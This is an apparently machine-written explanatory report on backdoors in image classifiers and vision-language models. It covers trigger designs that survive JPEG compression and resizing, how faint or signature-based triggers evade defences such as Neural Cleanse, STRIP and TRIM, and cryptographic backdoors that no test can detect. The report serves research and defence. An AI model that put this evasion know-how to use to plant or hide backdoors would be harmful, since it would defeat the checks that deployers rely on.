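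Shrinking a larger picture has a similar effect. Suppose a program halves a photograph's width and height by replacing every block of four pixels with their average. Red values of 182, 184, 181 and 184 average 182.75, which rounds to 183. If the trigger raises the 182 to 183, the average becomes exactly 183, so the result doesn't change. In about one block in four, the trigger does change the rounded result, by one full level. Either way, the result's lowest bit depends on all four pixels and no longer carries the attacker's digit. The chance that all 36 bits match is back to about 1 in 69 billion.

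An attacker who wrote the surrounding program could make it check for the trigger before resizing the image. The trigger would then only have to survive any changes made to the file before the program received it.

Mild resizing can also defeat learned triggers, even though they don't depend on exact bits. In the 2023 paper *Color Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues shrank the small CIFAR-10 test pictures by two pixels and filled the gap with black. A faint calculated pattern from the 2019 study described earlier then succeeded 12.2% of the time, down from 99.9%, while a visible patch still succeeded 75.2% of the time.

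### JPEG compression

JPEG files save space by storing a picture approximately. The program that makes them separates brightness from colour, often halves the resolution of the colour part, and divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from even brightness to a fine checkerboard. The amount of each pattern, called a frequency value, is

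F(u, v) = ¼ × C(u) × C(v) × Σ (p − 128) × cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] × cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16].

p is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, and the sum covers all 64 pixels. The numbers u and v run from 0 to 7 and set how fine the pattern is across and down the block. C is 1/√2 when the u or v it applies to is 0, and 1 otherwise.

So far the program has barely lost any information. The loss comes when it divides each frequency value by a step size, q, and rounds:

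stored number = round(F / q).

To open the picture, a program multiplies each stored number by its step size, q, and adds the patterns back together. A quality setting from 1 to 100 controls the step sizes, and lower settings make them larger. Steps are generally largest for the finest patterns, which people see poorly.

In a plain grey block where every pixel is 182, the frequency value for even brightness is 8 × (182 − 128) = 432, and the other 63 are zero. Suppose the top left pixel rises to 183 in all three colours, the largest brightness change that the kitten trigger can make to a pixel. The table shows four of the 64 frequency values, with the standard step sizes for quality 75, a common default.

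| Pattern | Original value | Value after the change | Step | Changed value ÷ step | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even brightness | 432 | 432.125 | 8 | 54.016 | 54 |
| Slowest wave across | 0 | 0.173 | 6 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Slowest wave in both directions | 0 | 0.240 | 6 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Finest checkerboard | 0 | 0.010 | 50 | 0.0002 | 0 |

None of the 64 values changes by more than 0.24, and the smallest step is 5, so the program rounds each one to the same number it would have stored for the original block. When somebody opens the file, all 64 pixels are 182 again.

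A checkerboard that moves every pixel in the block up or down by one level is a much larger change, but it also disappears. Most of it goes into the value for the finest frequency, which rises to 6.6 and still rounds to zero with a step of 50. This is a problem for attackers, because fine alternating patterns are among the easiest for a model to learn. Raising all 64 pixels by one level does survive, because it lifts the value for even brightness from 432 to 440, which changes the stored number from 54 to 55.

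In textured areas such as fur, JPEG rounding typically shifts many pixels by a few levels, which scrambles their lowest bits whether or not the trigger changed them. Even quality 100, where every rounding step is 1, is unlikely to preserve the trigger. If we treat the rounding errors as random, about nine in ten brightness values would be unchanged, but the chance of 36 all being unchanged is only about 4%. Converting between colour formats adds more rounding errors.

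### Screenshots and printed photographs

A screenshot records the pixels on the screen, which may differ from those in the file. The kitten trigger could survive if the screen shows the photograph at its original size with its colours unadjusted, and the person crops the screenshot exactly and saves it without loss. But many phones and laptops enlarge pictures to suit their dense screens, and colour management often changes their colour values. Cropping the screenshot one pixel too far to the left would break the trigger, because the test would read 36 neighbouring values instead.

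The trigger has no realistic chance of working if someone prints the kitten picture and photographs the print. The printer turns each colour into a pattern of ink dots, and the camera measures the light they reflect on a new grid of pixels that doesn't line up with the old one. Lighting alone can hide a one-level change. On the usual brightness scale, about 1.2% more light is enough to raise a grey value from 182 to 183 across the whole print.

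### Backdoor attacks on compressed training pictures

*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) tests whether models can still learn faint triggers when every picture, clean or poisoned, is compressed before training. The paper argues that this is normal, since people usually compress large datasets to store and send them. The attacker in these tests could alter the data but not the training process.

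The researchers tested three established triggers: WaNet's warp, BppAttack's reduced colours, and FTrojan, which spreads faint changes across the whole picture by altering its frequency values. They report that all three have high success rates without compression. In earlier tests, WaNet and BppAttack succeeded about 99% of the time. The table gives success rates after JPEG compression for two network designs.

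| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Traffic signs, ResNet18 | Traffic signs, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 10.8% | 11.3% | 30.0% | 14.2% |
| BppAttack | 43.9% | 13.0% | 43.2% | 24.4% |
| WaNet | 73.3% | 17.4% | 72.0% | 58.6% |

FTrojan failed almost completely on CIFAR-10, where even a model with no backdoor could show an attack success rate of about 10% if the test includes pictures of the target class. WaNet held up best, probably because a warp moves whole edges and relies less on fine detail, but its success on CIFAR-10 still depended heavily on the network.

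Two clean-label attacks did no better. On traffic signs, they succeeded 10% and 17% of the time after compression with a neural network trained to compress images. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the loss of fine detail. When they removed the finest patterns from triggered test pictures without compressing them, the success rate also fell sharply.

Their remedy for the attacker is to influence how the compressor spreads its errors over the picture, so that the decompressed picture still contains a signal the model can learn. They used this idea both to rescue old triggers and to create a new one. They then compressed the traffic signs again, this time with ordinary JPEG:

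| Trigger | Before the second compression | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued FTrojan | 89% | 26% | 18% | 11% |
| New trigger, two versions | 100% | 97% | 89–96% | 73–80% |

The rescued trigger survived the compression that the attacker had prepared for, but not a further round of compression that the attacker didn't control. The new trigger was much more durable. People were also bad at spotting it, with an error rate of 52%, compared with 8% for a visible patch. The new trigger's PSNR was about 37 dB, so it changes the picture far more than the kitten trigger does.

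A trigger pattern designed to withstand one compressor may not withstand another. Li and colleagues recalculated the pattern of one of the clean-label attacks to withstand a particular neural compressor. The attack's success rate with that compressor rose from 24% to 68%, but the recalculated pattern succeeded only 11% of the time with a different neural compressor.

### Colour shifts and compression marks as triggers

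Two designs from 2023 gave up some of the usual features of hidden triggers to become more robust or easier to use. Jiang and colleagues shifted the colour of the whole picture. They added the same three numbers to every pixel:

p′ = p + t,

where p is the pixel's original colour and t is the shift. A search procedure looked for a shift that a model would learn easily, while keeping the altered pictures within set limits for PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

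With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the colour shift succeeded 97.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.2% on ImageNet photographs. After Jiang and colleagues compressed the CIFAR-10 test pictures at JPEG quality 75, it still succeeded 96.9% of the time. The same compression cut the visible patch's success rate from nearly 100% to 41.6%, and the faint calculated pattern's from 99.9% to 9.2%. In the shrinking test, the colour shift succeeded 93.6% of the time.

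The calculation for the grey block helps explain why. Compression preserves a block's average colour much better than its fine detail, but the shift has to be much larger than one level to stand out from the normal variation between photographs. Jiang and colleagues say their pictures look natural to somebody who hasn't seen the originals, a weaker standard of invisibility than the kitten trigger meets.

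WaNet succeeded only 13% of the time on compressed CIFAR-10 pictures in Jiang and colleagues' tests, compared with 73% on ResNet18 in the later study by Li and colleagues. An important difference is that Jiang and colleagues compressed only the test pictures, so the model had learned the trigger in its original form. Li and colleagues also compressed the training pictures, which gave the model a chance to learn whatever remained of the trigger.

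The other 2023 design uses the damage done by compression as the trigger. In *Everyone Can Attack*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) poisoned pictures by saving them as JPEG files and changing their labels. The model learned to recognise the faint marks that compression leaves all over a picture. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time on four image collections. On CIFAR-10, poisoning about 50 of the 50,000 pictures was enough for a success rate of nearly 100%, but only with heavy compression.

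This attack takes no technical skill, but the attacker has little control over when the backdoor activates. Many photographs are already JPEG files, so a service that accepts both compressed and uncompressed images could give the target label to ordinary users' photographs. The backdoor can also respond to related formats. When Yang and colleagues trained models on marks left by WebP, another compressed format, JPEG files activated the backdoor 86% to 100% of the time.

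If every picture goes through the same compression, the marks no longer set the poisoned ones apart. When Li and colleagues tested the trigger under these conditions, it succeeded 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 31% of the time on photographs of faces. They note that the attack was designed for a different setting. The face photographs in the original experiment were already JPEG files and the attack worked on them every time, so a second save as JPEG can still leave recognisable marks.

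### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take in pictures and produce text, such as captions or answers to questions. Researchers have planted backdoors in them that respond to faint triggers, though not to changes as small as one level. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, from August 2026, tested LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL and MiniGPT-v2, three models that anyone can download.

The attacker poisons the training data with photographs that have a small, visible picture in one corner and a caption describing only that picture. The model learns to describe whatever appears in the corner and ignore the rest. The attacker can later choose a new caption and calculate a faint pattern that produces nearly the same activity inside the model as a small picture matching that caption. The model could then give a kitten photograph a caption about a lion, even if no lion appeared in the poisoned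 data.

The table gives the share of test photographs for which the model's caption was close enough in meaning to the attacker's. The photographs came from Flickr8k, a collection of captioned pictures.

| Largest change to a colour value | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 69% | 61% | 65% |
| 16 levels | 86% | 78% | 82% |

An unpoisoned model produced the attacker's caption less than 2% of the time when shown the same faint patterns, so the effect came almost entirely from the backdoor. The poisoned LLaVA models also scored about as well as the clean one on two standard tests.

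In a separate test with a single caption, shrinking the pictures reduced the success rate of the 16-level trigger from 93.5% to 86.8%, and flipping them reduced it to 85.7%. These patterns are therefore fairly robust, but they differ greatly from the kitten trigger because they can alter every pixel in a 64-by-64 corner, more than 4,000 in all, by up to 16 levels. The experiments also do not show whether the strongest commercial models, whose developers control the training data, could be poisoned in this way.

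### What the attacker needs at the moment of use

A trigger is most useful if the attacker can control it where the model operates, according to the documentation of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. To control the kitten trigger, the attacker would need to control the digital file.

The file must be in a format that preserves every pixel, such as PNG, and nothing may resize, compress or recolour it before it reaches the model. A website that passes uploads straight to the classifier might meet these conditions. But many services process uploads before storing or analysing them, and an outside attacker usually can't turn that off.

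The kitten trigger can't be used against a model that takes its images from a street or doorway camera unless the attacker can also alter the camera's digital output. An attacker with that much access could often replace the whole picture and wouldn't need a backdoor. An imperceptible trigger is most useful when a person will also look at the picture, or when the service keeps a copy that somebody may check later.

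An attacker who uses a physical trigger, such as the sticker on the stop sign, needs no access to the image file and can wear some triggers. The taxonomy from NIST (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers poisoned face-recognition systems to respond to objects such as sunglasses and earrings. People can see these triggers but may not find them suspicious.

### Has anyone used one?

In 2019, the University of Chicago reported that there were no documented criminal uses of backdoors in neural networks. That still appears to be true for models that analyse images. NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. It lists three real cases of poisoning:

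- In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day.
- At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter.
- Somebody submitted altered copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, which led to the misclassification of that type of ransomware.

In all three of these cases, attackers exploited a system that kept learning from new data after its release, and none involved a backdoor in an image classifier.

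Researchers have shown that deployed vision models can be attacked, according to the threat catalogue PromptRiskDB. They extracted models from mobile apps and added a backdoor to the finished files. The backdoor consisted of a small network that detects a visible physical object and a rule that replaces the model's answer when the object appears. It has the same basic structure as the kitten backdoor, but a camera can capture its trigger.

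Attackers may also find models they can tamper with. *Silent Sabotage* describes face-recognition and traffic-monitoring systems that the security company Trend Micro found in online software stores with no access protection. The company believes it found the weaknesses before any attacker used them.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, and the model's owner might mistake a few wrong labels for normal error. But criminals also have easier options that don't require tampering with a model's training. NIST reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Other attackers got past a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images.

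### Official guidance

Vassilev and colleagues suggest in the NIST taxonomy that developers protect against poisoning aimed at particular pictures by controlling access to training data, checking the data before use, and keeping records of where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. They warn that attacks through suppliers are harder to prevent, especially if the attacker controls the training code, and call protection against them a critical open problem.

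The TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models, whose training the user often can't inspect. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call the threat real, but illustrate it with a hypothetical attack on a system that detects network intrusions. They found that defenders can reduce the threat from a backdoor, but can't yet be certain of removing it completely.

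Reese and colleagues advise organisations to set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before critical use. They also recommend several layers of protection, including choosing data carefully, checking a model's origin, filtering inputs and monitoring the model's behaviour. For the kitten trigger, checking where the code came from matters most, though routinely compressing input images as JPEGs would also help.

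## Can the backdoor be found or removed?

Defenders can look for a backdoor in the training pictures, in the finished model, or in each picture as it arrives. Most methods assume something about the trigger, such as that it covers a small area or looks the same in every picture, and they tend to fail when the assumption is wrong. Several of them fail on the kitten trigger. Almost any change to a photograph disables this trigger, but the backdoor stays in the model, so the trigger can still work in the next photograph.

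### Searching the training pictures

Poisoned pictures can look normal to people and still produce unusual activity inside the model. A defence called activation clustering uses this in four steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run the training pictures back through it and record the numbers that reach the last layer.
3. Take one label at a time, such as "lion", and sort its pictures into two groups by these numbers.
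4. If the groups are clearly separate, treat one as poisoned, remove it and train again.

The method assumes that the model represents a triggered teapot differently from a real lion, but assumes nothing about how visible the trigger is. Tajalli and colleagues found that BppAttack separated poisoned pictures from clean ones about as clearly as a patch did on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures poisoned, the silhouette scores were 0.500 for BppAttack and 0.507 for the patch. WaNet scored 0.382, partly because its poisoned pictures split into subgroups according to what they originally showed. The researchers calculated these scores knowing which pictures were poisoned. A defender wouldn't know this and would probably do somewhat worse.

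Defenders can also examine the pictures themselves. They convert each picture to frequency values using the same wave patterns as JPEG compression, sort these values into bands from coarse to fine, and look for unusually strong bands. This assumes that the trigger concentrates its energy in a few bands. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compared the frequency values of pictures with and without a trigger, and found the largest difference in the seventh band. That comparison used the clean original of each picture, which a defender rarely has.

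Frequency patterns would not reveal the kitten trigger. Changing a single pixel spreads a little energy over every frequency band, and the squared changes in the photograph add up to only 18. Storing the picture in whole colour levels has already introduced rounding errors. Their squares average about 1/12 per value and add up to about 12,500 over 150,528 values, roughly 700 times the trigger's total. If the attacker wrote the 36-bit test into the program, the training set also contains no poisoned pictures to find.

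### Neural Cleanse

People who download a finished model often don't have its training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a search for backdoors that needs only the model and some correctly labelled clean pictures. It relies on the idea that a backdoor makes the model's answer easier to change. Making a model without a backdoor call every picture a lion would require painting over a large part of each picture, but a small corner is enough if the model has a patch backdoor that makes it answer "lion".

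The search describes a possible trigger by a mask m and a pattern Δ. Each pixel has a mask value between 0 and 1, and each colour value x in that pixel becomes

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ.

With m = 0 the pixel stays as it was, and with m = 1 the pattern replaces it completely. For each label t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

L(f(x′), t) + λ × Σm

over the clean pictures. The first term is small when the model gives label t to the altered pictures, and the second is small when the mask is small. The procedure adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures still receive the label.

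The result is one mask size, Σm, for every label. The last step checks whether any label has an unusually small one:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a model has ten labels, and the mask sizes are 88, 92, 95, 97, 99, 102, 105, 108 and 110 for nine of them and 20 for "lion". The median is 98 and the MAD is 6.5, so the index for "lion" is 78 / 9.64, or about 8.1. If the mask size for "lion" were 90, the index would be only 0.8 and the model would pass.

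Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models with visible triggers that covered about 1% to 7% of the picture. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models were below 2. The search found the infected label every time, but it wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels in one face-recognition model. A full search of that model took 5.2 hours, and a version that dropped unpromising labels early took 1.3 hours.

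### Where the mask misleads

The method suits patches because a patch has a small mask. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, and the index fell below 2 once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. They noted that people would easily spot such a large patch. An imperceptible trigger can cover the whole picture without being spotted.

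Raising a mid-grey value of 128 by eight levels takes a mask value of at least 8/127, or 0.063. Over the 50,176 pixels of the kitten photograph, this adds up to about 3,160, roughly the same as a solid patch of 56 by 56 pixels. A trigger that people can't see may therefore have a mask as large as those found for unpoisoned labels, making it hard to pick out by size. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports the same weakness with triggers made from natural-looking reflections, which can escape detection even if the search reconstructs them correctly. It also describes the opposite error, in which the search finds a pattern that works almost perfectly for an unpoisoned label.

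A trigger spread across an image can still be detected. In the 2019 study of triggers hidden in the lowest bits, Li and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected their backdoors when the trigger worked on any picture, but failed when it worked only on pictures with one original label. In one such failure, the target label was 7 and Neural Cleanse flagged 0, 1 and 2. The original Neural Cleanse paper had already described this weakness and proposed a separate search for every pair of original and target labels. That worked on handwritten digits, but it multiplies the computing time by the number of labels.

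Triggers that differ from picture to picture cause a more basic problem, because the formula has a single Δ for every picture. WaNet, for instance, may brighten a pixel in one photograph and darken the same pixel in another. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, observed that searches for a fixed pattern therefore miss triggers such as a change of image style. A 2025 survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, warns that methods designed for compact patches can fail badly on blended, frequency-based or picture-specific triggers.

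The search has almost no chance of finding the kitten trigger, even though the trigger fits the formula. Painting over the 12 secret pixels with any colours that have the right lowest bits would get every picture labelled "lion", and a mask size of 12 would stand out at once. But the search relies on gradual improvement, and going from 18 matching bits to 19 doesn't raise the "lion" score.

Searches for similar backdoors have also failed. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) built logic gates into a vision transformer that activated the backdoor only when enough parts of the trigger were present. The standard search returned extremely large masks. When the researchers limited the mask to 2% of the pixels, the five most suspicious candidates worked on at most 0.39% of pictures, and the search did not identify the target label. Neural Cleanse also missed the architectural backdoor of Ma and colleagues, which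 responds to one-level changes. This result is weaker evidence because Neural Cleanse looks for a shortcut to one particular label, while that backdoor spoils the answer without choosing a label.

### Repairing the model

If a search finds a trigger, the defender can use it to repair the model. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this:

- In pruning, they compared each neuron's activity on clean pictures with its activity on pictures containing the reconstructed trigger. They then switched off the neurons with the largest difference.
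- In unlearning, they trained the model for one more pass on a tenth of the original data, after adding the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those pictures and keeping the correct labels.

They compared unlearning with plain fine-tuning, which means further training on clean pictures alone. The table gives their results for the traffic-sign model.

| Treatment | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
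|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Fine-tuning on clean pictures | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| Pruning 30% of neurons in the second-to-last layer | nearly 0% | 91.5% |
| Unlearning | 0.1% | 92.9% |

Fine-tuning barely helped against *BadNets* backdoors, and the attack still succeeded more than 93% of the time in all four models that had them. Clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't correct the model's response to it. Fine-tuning worked much better on two models whose attackers had adjusted only a few specific neurons, cutting the attack's success rate to 10.9% in one and zero in the other.

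How well pruning works depends heavily on which layer is pruned. In one face-recognition model, the second-to-last layer had only 160 neurons, many of which served both the backdoor and normal recognition. Pruning neurons in that layer reduced clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. When Wang and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer instead, the attack success rate fell below 1% in all four *BadNets* models, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8 percentage points.

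A newer kind of pruning, which doesn't need the trigger, uses the weights to calculate how strongly each channel could amplify a change in its input, then removes the most sensitive channels. In the CIFAR-10 models of Tajalli and colleagues, the highest sensitivity was 6.1 for a clean model, 6.6 for one backdoored with a patch and 9.4 for one backdoored with BppAttack. Retraining alone changes these figures by about 17%, so the patch model doesn't stand out, but the BppAttack model probably does, and its backdoor may be easier to remove even though its trigger is fainter.

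These repairs change only the weights, so none of them would affect a 36-bit test in the program around the kitten classifier. Even unlearning with the exact trigger would not remove the test. Somebody would have to delete it or run the classifier in a program they trust.

### What remains after a repair

Most studies call a repair successful if the original trigger stops working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, from March 2026, tested whether other inputs could still activate the backdoor. The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Like Karayalçin and colleagues, they calculated the average direction, d, in which the trigger pushes the model's internal activity. They then looked for small changes to a picture x that would increase

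−L(f(x), target label) + β × (h(x) · d),

where h(x) is the activity just before the last layer and β sets the importance of the second term. The first term rewards changes that bring the model closer to the target label, and the second rewards those that push its activity in the trigger's direction. The search calculates a new pattern for every picture and limits how far any colour value can move, to 8, 16 or 32 levels in different tests.

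The table shows the results of two repair methods on CIFAR-10. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to match the internal activity of a clean model. "Input-Aware" is an attack in which a neural network generates a different trigger for each picture.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | New triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New triggers after NAD |
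|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Guessing would give a success rate of about 10%, so nearly all of these repairs worked by the usual standard. The new triggers still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time.

The researchers also gave the defender the real trigger and fine-tuned the models on triggered pictures with correct labels. This mostly preserved clean accuracy and reduced the original trigger's success rate to about chance, except for Input-Aware. Many of the new triggers still worked. Unlearning the new triggers didn't help much either. After the CIFAR-10 model with the *BadNets* backdoor had unlearned one set, a fresh search with a limit of eight levels succeeded 97% of the time.

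Some of these new triggers may be adversarial changes that would also fool a model without a backdoor. Before any repair, a standard search that ignored the direction d made the same *BadNets* model give the target label on 98% of pictures, again with a limit of eight levels. The paper doesn't report how often either search succeeds on a model without a backdoor, so it is unclear how much of the remaining weakness comes from the poisoning. Still, the results show that disabling the known trigger is poor evidence that a model is safe.

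The paper's argument also depends on the trigger surviving small disturbances, as most learned triggers do. The kitten trigger does not survive them, and a search of this kind is no more likely to find its 36 bits than Neural Cleanse is.

### Checking each picture as it arrives

A defender who can't inspect or change the model can still screen its inputs. STRIP, one of the defences in the overview by Guo and colleagues, blends the incoming picture with each of about 100 clean ones and runs the mixtures through the model. It then calculates how uncertain the model is about each mixture:

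H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to label k. With ten labels, H is 0 if the model is certain and about 2.3 if it finds all ten equally likely. Mixtures of two ordinary pictures tend to confuse the model. If a mixture contains a strong trigger, the model still confidently gives the target label, so a low average H is a warning sign.

STRIP caught 96% to 100% of triggered pictures on three small-image collections and passed at least 98% of clean ones, but it made classification more than six times slower. It relies on the trigger surviving blending, and the kitten trigger doesn't survive because averaging two pictures scrambles the lowest bits. The model would respond to the mixtures as it does to mixtures made from clean pictures, so STRIP would pass the original file, which still activates the backdoor.

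A second classifier would probably do better. In another method that Guo and colleagues describe, the defender trains a separate model on trusted pictures and raises an alarm when the two models give different answers. The separate model would classify the altered photograph as a kitten, so the answer "lion" would raise the alarm no matter how small the trigger was. Ordinary mistakes also raise the alarm, and on small pictures of clothing the method caught 79% of triggered pictures but stopped 19% of clean ones. A version that also checks for unusual internal features caught 90% of triggered pictures on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and passed at least 90% of clean ones.

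### Repainting suspicious regions

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, went further and tried to restore the correct label. Their method, called TRIM, dates from September and needs neither the model's weights nor any clean pictures. It works as follows:

1. A general-purpose program divides the picture into regions, such as an ear, a collar or a patch of wall.
2. TRIM sets aside regions that cover more than a quarter of the picture, since these probably show the main object or the background.
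3. It repaints each remaining region to match its surroundings and runs the new picture through the classifier.
4. If the label changes, it marks the region as suspicious.
5. It repaints all the suspicious regions in the original picture and uses the label the classifier gives to the result.

The main tests covered five attacks, with 10% of the training pictures poisoned. ImageNet-10 is a collection of larger photographs in ten classes. For comparison, the table includes ShrinkPad, an older defence that shrinks the picture and fills in the border.

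| Defence | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | ImageNet-10, attack success | ImageNet-10, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 91.9% | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| ShrinkPad | 8.8% | 73.3% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| TRIM | 3.8% | 85.8% | 5.1% | 76.8% |

TRIM stopped most attacks but lowered clean accuracy by about five or six percentage points. Without a defence, attacks on ImageNet-10 succeeded 78.5% of the time on average, but that average includes one attack that succeeded only 10.5% of the time. TRIM did worst against Input-Aware triggers, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time, compared with 98.1% without it. It can also be slow. Repainting each region took about six seconds with an image generator, although a simpler method took 0.02 seconds.

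The triggers in the main tests were 3 by 3 pixels, so the results provide little evidence about faint patterns that cover a whole picture. If such a pattern still works no matter which single region TRIM repaints, no region will look suspicious.

The kitten trigger has the opposite weakness, since one wrong bit is enough to disable it. Repainting a region that contains a single trigger pixel would break the test seven times out of eight, because the three new lowest bits have only a one-in-eight chance of matching. Suppose the regions TRIM examines cover a fifth of the photograph. The chance that it finds nothing is then

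(0.8 + 0.2 × 1/8)¹² = 0.825¹², or about 10%.

TRIM would therefore mark at least one region about nine times in ten, and repainting that region would restore the label "kitten". Nobody appears to have tried this on a trigger made of one-level colour changes.

### Rounding and noise

Defenders can also clean every picture without checking it for a trigger. Some recent methods use an image generator to rebuild the whole picture, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* reports that this can neutralise many invisible triggers. Another method, which needs less computation, removes the finest patterns from the picture. Yang and colleagues found that this suppressed their checkerboard trigger, although attackers who know which defence to expect can often design a trigger that survives it.

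Adding random noise only partly protects against learned triggers. One method that Guo and colleagues describe makes 22 noisy copies of each picture and uses the label the model gives most often. The attack still succeeded 10% of the time on handwritten digits and 50% on CIFAR-10, and classification took more than 23 times as long. Accuracy on clean pictures was at least 90%. The method relies on the trigger covering few pixels, so that noise damages it before the rest of the picture.

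Much smaller changes are enough to break the kitten trigger. If a program changes one in ten colour values, chosen at random, by a single level, the chance that all 36 bits survive is 0.9³⁶, or about 2%. Rounding every value to an even number sets all the lowest bits to 0, so the test fails unless the secret string is 36 zeros. Neither change should noticeably affect clean accuracy.

The cleaning has to happen before the picture reaches the attacker's code, which could otherwise read the original bits. Cleaning also leaves the backdoor in the model, so a picture containing the trigger can still activate it if it skips the cleaning step.

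### Ten defences compared

Tajalli and colleagues tested ten defences on their CIFAR-10 and Imagenette models to see whether the footprints they had measured were useful in practice. Three of the defences, including Neural Cleanse, reconstruct triggers. Four, including STRIP, look for suspicious images, and three repair the model.

Simply comparing footprints with defence results would be misleading, because a backdoor that never worked properly is easy to "remove". The researchers therefore used regression to subtract the effects of the image collection and the attack's original success rate from both measures. They checked whether attacks with smaller footprints than expected also escaped a defence more often than expected.

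Whether a defence worked depended on what it inspects. The results of trigger reconstruction were most closely related to footprints in the picture, those of detecting suspicious pictures to footprints in the internal features, and those of pruning and repair to footprints in the weights. No footprint predicted the results of all ten defences, and no defence worked as a general test for backdoors. An attack that escapes one defence may still be easy to catch with another, so it makes sense to combine defences that inspect different things. For the kitten model, these have to include a check of the program code, which none of the ten examines.

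## Can a backdoor be hidden so well that no test finds it?

The ten defences in the previous section each look for a particular kind of trace, so their failures don't show that a backdoor is undetectable in principle. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors escape every test a computer could run in a reasonable time. But each proof applies only to certain models and kinds of access, and nearly all assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. The proofs also don't rule out defences that disable a backdoor without finding it.

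### Digital signatures

A model has to contain the 36 secret digits to check for the kitten trigger, so anyone who finds the digits can use them. A digital signature avoids this problem with two keys. The signer keeps a private key that produces signatures and publishes a second key that can only check them.

A small example of RSA, a well-known signature scheme, shows how this can work. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the message is the number 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

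4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16.

The signature is 16. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the power of 3 and again keep the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4.

The remainder is the original message, so the signature is valid. The private key is easy to work out in this example because 33 is 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor with today's computers. Real schemes also scramble the message before signing it, which blocks some simple forgeries.

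Cryptographers call a signature scheme secure only if a forger has almost no chance of producing a new valid pair of message and signature, even after requesting valid signatures on as many messages as they like. "Almost no chance" means that, as the key length n grows, the probability eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fixed power of 1/n.

### A trigger that depends on the picture

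Goldwasser and colleagues replace the fixed secret string with a signature. They divide the input into three parts: w, which holds most of the input; y, a single digit for the answer the attacker wants; and σ, the space for a signature. If h is the original model, with answers between −1 and 1, the backdoored model is

h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of w and y, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

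The attacker uses the private key to sign w and y, and writes the signature into σ. The model contains only the public key.

A 512-bit signature, a common length, could be stored in 512 of the kitten photograph's 150,528 lowest bits. About half of those bits would already be right, so around 256 values would change by one level. The PSNR would be about 76 dB, compared with 87 dB for the 36-digit trigger, but people would be just as unlikely to notice the change. Copying the 512 bits into a photograph of a teapot would not activate the backdoor, because the signature is valid only for that kitten photograph. This trigger would also be more fragile, since changing any signed value by one level would invalidate the signature, whereas the simpler trigger depends on only 36 values. The attack by Ngo and colleagues, described earlier, put signatures into pictures in a similar way.

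Testing can't expose this backdoor if forging a signature is infeasible. The clean and backdoored models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding an input on which they disagree without the private key would mean forging a signature.

This gives what Goldwasser and colleagues call black-box undetectability. A black-box test can submit inputs and observe the answers, but can't look inside the model. Let A be any efficient test of this kind that ends by answering "yes" or "no". The backdoor is undetectable if

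|P(A answers "yes" for a clean model) − P(A answers "yes" for a backdoored model)|

is negligible in the same sense as for signatures. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
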